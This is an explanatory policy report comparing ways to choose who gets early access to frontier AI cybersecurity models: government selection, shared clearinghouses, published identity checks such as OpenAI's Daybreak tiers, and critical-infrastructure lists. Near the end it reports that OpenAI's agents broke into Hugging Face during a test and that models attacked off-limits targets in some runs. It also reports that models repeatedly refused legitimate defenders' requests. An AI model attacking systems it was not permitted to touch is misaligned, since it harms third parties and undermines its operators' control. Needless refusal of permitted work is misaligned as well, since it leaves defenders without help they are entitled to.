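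Two newer bodies could change this. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety standards, including independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump promised it would consult consumers, religious organizations and critical-infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

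The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it commissioned a report on AI risks, including those to critical infrastructure, and began planning a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Its work covers critical infrastructure, but it has not publicly taken over choosing trusted partners.

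### Is "voluntary" review a form of licensing?

The administration defends its informal approach as a way to keep up with the technology. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in August that regulation would harm innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic has reorganized its own access program and changed its safeguards repeatedly since April, and slow rulemaking would have struggled to keep pace.

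Critics reply that the government now has the power of a licensing authority. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the administration influences who gets a model early and when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, so its consent is weak evidence that the process was voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion and added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

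In June, before the framework existed, Tillipman predicted that federal purchasing would make the review compulsory more gradually. An agency might first give bidders extra credit for using a model that has gone through the review, and later refuse to consider any other. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into law. Government contractors could also pass such a requirement on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that has no federal contract.

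The critics are largely right about the two launches in June. The Commerce Department stopped one developer by legal order, and the other held back its model at the government's request. It is less clear that the United States has a lasting system of licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose a general licensing system without authority from Congress, and Executive Order 14409 cites none.

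A defender waiting for access may care more about how the procedure works than what it is called. A well-designed licensing law would give applicants published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to challenge them. Section 5(c) of the order creates no enforceable rights, and the trusted-partner process has no published criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, though it objects to doing so in secret and without checks.

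### Does the government know enough to choose?

CISA's experience casts doubt on the government's readiness. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had obtained full access only about a week earlier and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The first Glasswing partners had been using the model for at least two months by then. Trump's June 2 order had given CISA 30 days to help hospitals, banks and utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the agency had to start advising others when it had barely used the model itself.

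It is unclear who caused the delay. If Anthropic was slow to admit CISA, the delay also counts against letting developers choose, since a company picking partners for the public's benefit should have put the national cyber agency near the top of its list. If the White House caused the delay, that suggests the government would be slow to choose partners.

Other parts of the government have more experience. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, and had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Tillipman argues that CAISI should run the public standards and that the NSA should supply classified threat information in a confidential annex. Trump's order instead gave the decision on covered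 models to the NSA. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order.

All of this experience is in testing models. Choosing defenders requires knowing which organizations are exposed, which can use a model well and which can keep it secure. The government may know more than Anthropic about which organizations are exposed. But it hasn't explained how it assessed any of the roughly 20 GPT-5.6 customers, so outsiders can't tell whether it used that knowledge.

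The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It sometimes exploits software flaws to gather foreign intelligence, and widespread early access would help defenders fix flaws it might want to use. The order does not address this conflict. The government is a major customer of the AI developers and gets first access to covered models to secure its own systems, so it may put its own needs ahead of other defenders'.

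Keeping experts independent of politicians is another difficulty. In November, AP sources said that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Closer White House control could make an elected president more clearly responsible for the center's decisions, but it could also make it harder for experts to give unwelcome advice. The case for government selection relies on both democratic control and expert judgment, and an agency needs some protection from political control to provide that judgment. The administration's separate dispute with Anthropic makes that protection more important.

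### The British comparison

The United Kingdom has concentrated on testing. It set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let the institute test their models before release. This gives the government expert knowledge of new models without requiring it to pick which companies may use them, but it depends on developers' willingness to share.

That weakness became obvious in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to a set of US organizations. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as part of the justification that "they're American companies".

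Even Britain had to wait for access, despite its experienced, well-funded testing body and close alliance with the United States. So for most countries, leaving the choice to national governments would mean leaving it to the US government, at least for American models. The argument from democratic accountability is weak for a British hospital, because the British public doesn't elect the US government.

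### How the four applicants would fare

Nationality would probably determine whether the small security firm in a country that is neither an ally nor an adversary gets early access. The June export controls covered all foreign nationals, and Mythos 5.1 went first to US organizations, so the firm would almost certainly miss the early period, however skilled it was.

The order's text gives the rural hospital the best claim, because section 2(c)(iii) names rural hospitals among the operators that CISA should help. The hospital probably wouldn't be among the first 20 or so trusted partners, but it could reasonably hope for a security service that uses a covered model.

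The volunteer maintainer would probably be left out. The order lists agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, but does not mention people who maintain open-source code. A volunteer is also unlikely to know anyone in Washington. The June controls would have covered a maintainer who was a foreign national, even one living in the United States.

The competing security vendor might do better if the government chose than if Anthropic did, since the government doesn't share in the profits of the vendor's rival. But with no published criteria, the vendor would have to persuade officials that it deserved a place. A large American vendor would probably succeed, while a smaller one might not even learn which officials to ask.

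## The case for a shared clearinghouse or industry body

A developer choosing alone may favor its investors and customers, and a government may favor its own agencies and friends. A shared body would include both, along with the operators of critical infrastructure, so each could object to the others' favorites.

These parties also know different things. Anthropic can measure what its model can do, and intelligence agencies know which networks foreign hackers target. Banks may know that hundreds of them depend on the same small supplier of payment software, which Anthropic and the NSA have no reason to know about.

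The best argument for a shared body is probably that it could track who is scanning what. If four companies with early access all scan the same popular code library, its maintainers may get four reports of each flaw while nobody scans a less famous library. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard identifiers to publicly known flaws, participants said AI was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to fixing flaws. A shared body could give the next early-access place to a defender whose software nobody had scanned. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this well separately, because each sees only its own customers.

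No shared body is known to choose who gets early access today. The closest institutions are ISACs, a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, and a few industry consortia, all of which mainly share information.

### How an ISAC works

An ISAC collects warnings from its members and passes them on to the others, anonymously if the sender prefers. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, started in 1999 and is open to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. Members fund it through annual dues, with larger firms paying more, and executives from member firms sit on its board. Members share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses a hacker is using, along with news of vulnerabilities and advice on dealing with them. Color-coded labels show how widely recipients may share each item.

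FS-ISAC could help developers choose defenders because it already knows which firms are genuine and has experience trusting them with sensitive information. Anthropic accepts membership in FIRST, the association of incident response teams, as evidence of a testing firm's skill, and developers could similarly accept an ISAC's recommendation.

But ISAC members would have different incentives when allocating early access than they do when sharing warnings. If FS-ISAC admits another bank, the existing members lose very little and gain a new source of information. Early access is scarce and can give a company a lead over its competitors, so members could benefit from keeping others out. A good record of sharing warnings is therefore weak evidence that an ISAC would allocate early access fairly. FS-ISAC would also struggle to decide whether a bank or a hospital should come first, since it only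 knows the financial industry.

### What happened to the AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would create and run it. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC without a specific sector, and that the plan also gave roles to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and to the National Cyber Director's office. The plan did not settle who could join.

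IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues that existing centers should handle this sharing. IT-ISAC had an obvious interest in that answer, but a new center would have had to build members' trust from nothing.

In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still in an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could not say when it would be ready. Four months later Trump ordered the creation of a different body, Gold Eagle, with the Treasury in charge and a 30-day deadline. The administration still does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle has taken over the most urgent part of its work, sharing information about flaws found with AI, but the AI-ISAC would also have dealt with threats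 to AI systems.

### How Gold Eagle works

Trump ordered the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Department of War, and participation is voluntary. Its job is to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones matter most and help distribute patches.

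Officials have given different accounts of how reports of flaws move through the program. In July, according to Cybersecurity Dive, they presented VINCE, an existing platform for handling vulnerability reports, as the core of the program, where anyone could report a flaw. In August, CISA put Gold Eagle before VINCE. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then open a case in VINCE.

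Coordinated disclosure happens on VINCE, where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can work on a fix before the flaw becomes public. Vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators then receive the confirmed findings and advice on fixing them. A White House official said a team of industry and government engineers would sort and fix the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

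The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that people who found a flaw without AI should still report it directly to VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center announced on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* that CISA would launch a successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on September 17 and require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. Finders who use the center's own form can give a pseudonym.

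The CERT Coordination Center, which built VINCE, has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. It is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that such centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. Those rules would also suit a body that selects defenders for early access, because its staff would have no product to sell and no rival to keep out. However, the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War, so it is more independent of industry than of the government.

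The clearinghouse is less of a partnership than its supporters suggest. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists six members under the order, all federal officials. Companies can take part, but the order does not make them members.

The White House has not named the participating companies. Anthropic has said it would take part, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the government would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement also left out how the program would choose which software to test, which operators would see the findings and how long the findings would be limited to participants. Even if Gold Eagle never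 decides who can use a model, it may decide who learns about a flaw first. For a hospital that can't fix its own software, early notice could matter more than access to the model.

### Does Gold Eagle approve who gets models?

CNBC reported in July that developers would need federal approval for their partners and that Gold Eagle would have a central role. Quartz (2026) attributed the claim about Gold Eagle to one person familiar with the matter. Despite the official denial, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* described the reported arrangement as a lasting transfer of power from the developers to the White House.

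The documents support a narrower reading. Section 2(d) covers scanning, flaws and patches. Early access to covered frontier models falls under section 3, and K&L Gates found that Gold Eagle did not change that process. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a tool for handling reports.

CNBC's source may have mixed up the two projects, which involve some of the same officials, or may have described a plan that the administration later dropped. The government influenced who got GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, but there is no public evidence that it did so through Gold Eagle.

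### Industry consortia

Companies have set up similar projects. The Linux Foundation created Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chainguard, a software security company, launched Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. Akrites and Athena focus on finding and fixing flaws in open-source software.

None of the three is known to choose who gets early access, and the decisions might not be much more independent if they did. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that Akrites and Athena involve frontier AI companies and members of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A committee drawn from Akrites and Athena would include many organizations that already have access.

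The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could in theory run one application process for all its members. But the forum has no publicly known role in selecting defenders, and its members are AI developers. If the forum rejected a hospital, the hospital might have no other leading developer to try.

### Large members, small members and rivals

A shared body can be open to everyone and still depend on a few large members. One example is the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which lets organizations exchange signs of attacks automatically. According to Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), from a research group at Georgia Tech, the number of participants fell 65% from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection that year.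 A member that supplies this much could get its way by threatening to leave.

Fees can also keep small organizations out, even when larger members pay more, and so can the time that membership takes. A rural utility with one IT worker may be able to afford the dues but unable to spare that worker for committee meetings. A shared body could waive fees for small members and reserve board seats for them. Someone else would then have to pay, and if that were Anthropic and OpenAI, the body would depend financially on the companies whose choices it was supposed to check. It would reduce this problem if developers committed to fixed contributions for several years, which they couldn't withdraw after losing a vote.

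Antitrust law is a further difficulty if security vendors vote on whether a competitor may use a valuable tool. The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacles to sharing threat information "a myth", because US competition authorities have long accepted genuine sharing. It is probably right, but acceptance of sharing doesn't imply approval of such votes. A sensible answer would be for members to agree on general criteria and leave individual applications to staff who don't work for any member. The staff would still need protection from members who disliked their decisions.

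### Dependence on the government

Government money would avoid most of the problem with fees, but governments can withdraw it. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, many of which have little money for security. In 2025 DHS suspended congressionally mandated funding for the center, according to a May 2026 letter from Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. DHS intended to move to a "new model" of support. Schumer argued that there could not be a worse time to weaken the center, given frontier AI's coming effects on cybersecurity. The center has since begun charging for membership, which shifted the cost of the federal cut to the local governments it serves.

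If a selecting body lost its funding in the same way, it might have to stop reviewing applications partway through a head start. The officials who controlled its budget could also influence its choices without voting on any applicant.

Gold Eagle also depends on Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with the government from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. Congress let the act lapse in September 2025, then revived it for short periods. When Gold Eagle launched, the latest extension was due to end on September 30, 2026. A White House official said in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that the act, even while in force, covers reports sent through a university's platform.

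This uncertainty could discourage companies from taking part. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that report flaws. He wanted stronger legal protections to reassure companies, which may be especially reluctant to disclose flaws that don't yet have a fix.

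### Could a clearinghouse do the work?

A month after Gold Eagle launched, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts were divided about it. Alex Stamos, who had also criticized the June export controls, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, thought it could be valuable if it checked reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers. But she warned that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", since other researchers will scan whatever they like.

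That weakens the argument that a shared body could steer early access toward software nobody had scanned. It would know what its own members were doing but little about anyone else. It could still do better than developers acting separately, as long as most of the organizations with the strongest models joined.

Moussouris also doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts, and thought the Treasury lacked the relationships the work requires. The Treasury's role makes some sense, because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. The Treasury would be less suited to running a body that selects defenders, because it knows banks much better than it knows water utilities.

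A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers. In November attackers got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). The report doesn't connect the breach to Gold Eagle, and VINCE began as a university platform rather than a Treasury one, so the breach is weak evidence about the clearinghouse's own security. A body that selects defenders wouldn't need to store flaws anyway, only applicants' details and a rough record of which software each member was scanning.

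The Internet Governance Project objects to a federal gatekeeper. It argues that defenders with direct access fix their own code faster than a clearinghouse could, and cites Glasswing as proof. Glasswing's results support direct access, but someone still had to choose its partners, and the group also thinks Glasswing's "club governance" needs to change. Its argument is much stronger against routing every flaw through the government than against sharing the decision about which defenders get access.

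A shared body would probably work best with a limited role at first. Existing ISACs could nominate organizations from their industries, a small independent staff could compare the nominations, and developers could refuse a nominee only for a stated security reason. Developers would keep control of the safeguards and could still cut off anyone who misused the model.

### Which applicants a shared body would admit

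The rural hospital would have a good chance of getting help because the health sector has its own ISAC, which could speak for hospitals unknown to Anthropic or the White House. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects information sharing to be most useful to small operators like this one. But the hospital would probably receive only alerts and patches, while the company that writes its software got direct early access.

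The competing security vendor would probably get in if independent staff handled its application. If its rivals voted on the application, they could delay it for months by asking for more evidence, without formally refusing it.

The volunteer maintainer doesn't belong to an industry with an ISAC, so an organization such as the Linux Foundation would need to nominate them. A maintainer of a library that thousands of products use could probably get a nomination, and the companies that depend on the library would have good reason to support it.

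Any body in which the US government had a veto would probably exclude the small testing firm abroad. The firm could report flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, as anyone can, but that wouldn't give it access to a model for finding them. An international industry body might admit the firm if banks it had worked for vouched for it, but US export controls could still block its access.

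## The case for admitting anyone who passes published checks

Developers, governments and shared bodies would probably each pick different defenders. The alternative to picking is to publish a set of checks open to anyone and admit everyone who passes. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, stated the principle in April, when he said that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

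Hand-picking favors organizations that the selecting body already knows. With published checks, a maintainer with no contacts in San Francisco or Washington can see what evidence to provide. A developer couldn't turn away a rival of one of its investors that passed the checks without breaking its own rules, and a politician trying to exclude one company would have to change the rules for everyone. Applicants would no longer have to show that they deserve one of a few places, and the selecting body would have to identify the check that a rejected applicant failed.

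Published checks can also handle far more applicants than a committee, which could not individually review the hundreds of thousands of defenders who may need the best tools. OpenAI proposed to use "clear, objective criteria", mainly "know your customer" identity verification like that used by banks, and to automate the process over time.

But checks only establish who qualifies. If computing power is scarce, or if a head start is worth more to an operating-system maker than to a small retailer, someone still has to decide who gets access first.

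### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February because its safeguards were getting in the way of honest security work. Individuals could verify their identity to be blocked less often. OpenAI also had an invite-only program from the beginning for researchers and teams that needed more permissive models, so it never relied on open checks alone.

In April, OpenAI announced an expansion of its cyber defense program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals verified themselves on a website, while companies requested access through an OpenAI representative. The top tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyze compiled software without its source code. At first, OpenAI gave that model only to vetted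 security vendors, organizations and researchers.

These numbers are much larger than the 50 or so organizations in Project Glasswing at the time, but most of the thousands in OpenAI's program were to get an existing model with fewer blocks, while Glasswing's members got Anthropic's strongest model.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first participants that OpenAI named: 17 companies, eight of them banks or other financial firms. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. The list doesn't cover the individuals who joined, but large companies evidently do well under either system.

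OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity program, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In June it let participating security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products. By then it had partnerships with seven national governments and with EU institutions, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. In August it reorganized trusted access into two tiers under the Daybreak name.

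### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI now offers four levels of access:

- Standard access needs no application. It covers everyday work such as reviewing and patching code, with the full safeguards.
- Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organizations. On some models it reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analyzing malware, responding to incidents and confirming that a reported flaw is real.
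- Daybreak Red is open only to organizations. It covers authorized penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defenses) and exploit development, and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for this work.
- GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, needs a separate approval on top of Red.

An example that OpenAI published in May shows how the access levels differ. When a user asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote and tested the exploit but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, built a tool to do that.

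The gap between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. These results show that most of the extra offensive ability requires the second, stricter approval. The test covered only high-risk work, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defense.

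Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Red. Anthropic's lowest tier, by comparison, gives individuals access to Mythos 5.2.

Members at every level may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or pass it on to customers. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

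### What the checks involve

An individual applying for Blue access must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a more secure login that includes a physical security key. OpenAI then verifies the person's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the process includes a government ID check.

An organization fills in a form and then verifies its business through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and decides which tier the organization may use, according to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an OpenAI document. The Red tier also requires single sign-on, which lets a company control its employees' logins centrally.

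None of these checks reveals what an applicant intends to do, since a criminal can hold a valid passport. Identity verification mostly works by making misuse riskier, because OpenAI can connect suspicious activity to a real person, ban that person and help the police. The security key helps stop attackers from stealing an honest member's account. Both measures depend on OpenAI watching how members use the models.

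### Where discretion comes back

Meeting every published requirement does not guarantee admission, because OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last is hard to call a check. A large security company can easily argue that it strengthens the ecosystem, while a school district's only security employee probably can't, though both do legitimate defensive work.

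Applicants who fail verification may never learn why, because OpenAI tells them that its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because an attacker who knows exactly which signals OpenAI looks for can prepare a false identity or front company to match. But each secret signal makes the process less like a published check and more like selection by OpenAI. A sensible compromise would be to publish the requirements and keep only the fraud-detection methods secret. OpenAI could then tell rejected applicants whether the problem was a missing document, an unsuitable use or suspected fraud.

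Access also depends on where people live and work. OpenAI can't approve an account for Daybreak outside the regions it serves, however good the applicant's evidence is. A freelance penetration tester can't apply for Red as an individual, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it "as an exception". In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

At the top level of access, OpenAI handpicks the users. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model went first to a select group of Red customers on November 5, with the rest due to follow over the coming weeks. The US government can also overrule the whole system, as it did in June, when GPT-5.6 went only to organizations it had approved.

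Anthropic, which began by choosing its partners privately, now publishes more than OpenAI does about some of its requirements, such as the evidence it accepts from testing firms. But it warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval, and neither company admits everyone who passes its published checks.

### The trade-off between two errors

Even a fully automatic check will sometimes refuse a genuine defender or admit an attacker. Loosening the check usually lets in more of both.

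In an example with invented numbers, 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply. A strict check refuses 20% of the defenders and admits 5% of the attackers. A looser one refuses 5% of the defenders and admits 30% of the attackers.

| Hypothetical check | Defenders wrongly refused | Attackers wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,980 | 5 |
| Loose | 495 | 30 |

Moving to the loose check lets in 1,485 more defenders and 25 more attackers, or about 59 defenders for each attacker. The change is worthwhile if 59 extra defenders do more good than one extra attacker does harm. If monitoring stopped half of the admitted attackers before they did damage, the ratio would rise to about 119 defenders for each remaining attacker. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants were attackers, the ratio would be about 600 to one even without monitoring.

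Tiers make sense because an attacker would gain little from Blue access but could do great harm with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI can therefore check Blue applicants loosely, but equally loose checks for GPT-6 Cyber would be reckless.

But the arithmetic doesn't show how much harm one attacker does, or how to compare a crippled hospital with dozens of unpatched websites. Someone has to judge that, and at present OpenAI does. It has reasons both to admit applicants and to refuse them, because it earns money from members but would take the blame for an attack by one of them. Publishing the checks helps, since people can argue about a general rule before it affects anyone. Whoever designs the rule still has discretion, but exercises it in writing the rule rather than in deciding individual cases.

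It is hard to measure how often the checks admit attackers or reject defenders. Attackers try to look like defenders, and rejected defenders look much like rejected attackers. OpenAI could estimate wrongful refusals by having independent reviewers investigate a random sample of rejected applicants, but wrongful admissions would be harder to estimate.

### Evidence on refusals, delays and misuse

In its main announcements of the program from February to August, OpenAI did not say how many applicants it had rejected or how many members it had removed for misuse. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the checks are too strict or too loose.

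There is more evidence about models refusing legitimate requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Even approved users had this problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available only to them, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing. The completion rate later rose to 95%, which suggests that OpenAI had been wrongly refusing a lot of work by people it had already vetted.

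OpenAI warned in April that reviewing users would take time. Unlike Anthropic, it still gives no target time for a decision on any tier.

Automated checks can also fail for many people at once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Blue and apologized. Those removed had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting back in. OpenAI did not say how many people this affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

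OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and must work alongside other safeguards.

Verifying the user also doesn't stop a model from attacking unauthorized targets on its own. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned test. Riley describes a later test that gave models a hard task and placed easy targets nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in no runs. An honest, fully verified defender could therefore still cause an unauthorized attack, even under a stricter identity check.

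Finally, some defenders would pass the checks but can't afford to take part. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) found in June that high usage costs and shifting barriers made it almost impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced US models consistently. OpenAI responded in September with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services. That should help, though OpenAI has to choose who receives the money.

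### How the checks would treat the four applicants

The volunteer maintainer benefits most. Blue doesn't require an employer or a security certificate, so an adult maintainer with an ID, a paid plan and a security key would probably get in. A 17-year-old maintainer would be turned down because of age, even if many products used their library.

The rural hospital would probably also pass business verification and get Blue, which its small IT staff could use to investigate alerts. Riley reports that OpenAI is creating a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, but a hospital this small would have little use for it.

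The competing security vendor also has a good chance of being admitted. OpenAI already works with several direct rivals, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, and a vendor that passed the published checks would have a strong complaint if it were the only one left out. To sell a product built on the models, the vendor would need to be admitted to OpenAI's separate partner program.

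The small testing firm abroad again has the worst prospects. It can't get access if OpenAI doesn't serve its region. Even if OpenAI does, the firm needs Red for its main work, and Daybreak's ordinary terms exclude security services for outside clients, so it would have to persuade OpenAI to accept it as a partner.

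## Using legal lists of critical infrastructure to decide who qualifies

Published checks can show that an applicant is genuine, but they don't identify which genuine applicants matter most. The United States, the European Union and Australia each have legal lists or categories, created for other purposes, of organizations whose failure would do wide harm. A selecting body could use one of these to decide who qualifies for early access or who receives it first.

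Legal lists of critical infrastructure are attractive because officials wrote the rules for them before qualifying could give anyone early access to an AI model. The EU settled its categories in 2022, so nobody could have shaped them to favor Anthropic's investors or a president's friends. Being listed has also tended to bring extra duties, which gives companies little reason to lobby for it.

Some of that protection would disappear once a place on the list brought early access. Companies would start asking to be listed, and whoever controlled the list would in effect decide who gets access. How easily they could abuse that power depends on how each list works.

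### The United States

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) defines critical infrastructure as infrastructure so vital that its "incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact" on areas such as national security or the economy. The secretary of homeland security approves changes to the sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *White House releases National Security Memorandum on critical infrastructure security and resilience*. The sectors are public, but they are only categories, so a company in one has no certificate to show a developer. The healthcare sector also includes both village clinics and national hospital chains.

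A much narrower list, known as the Section 9 list, dates from 2013. Section 9 of Executive Order 13636 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to use "consistent, objective criteria" to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could cause "catastrophic regional or national effects". The government confidentially tells the owners that they are on the list and why, and they can ask for reconsideration.

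The government has already used this list to decide who gets help first. In the same 2013 order, the White House gave staff of listed operators priority for security clearances. In 2017 it ordered agencies to work out how they could support the cybersecurity of listed organizations. Adding early access to those benefits would not require a big legal change.

A committee advising CISA (2023) stressed the shortcomings of the Section 9 process and wanted any new list of "systemically important entities" to replace it. President Biden ordered such a list in April 2024. It covers organizations that "own, operate or otherwise control" infrastructure whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts", as quoted by the law firm Freshfields. A senior official said the new list would essentially replace the Section 9 list, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure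 blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024).

CISA compiles the new list with the agencies responsible for each sector. CISA will not publish the names, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* says the list will help set priorities for federal work.

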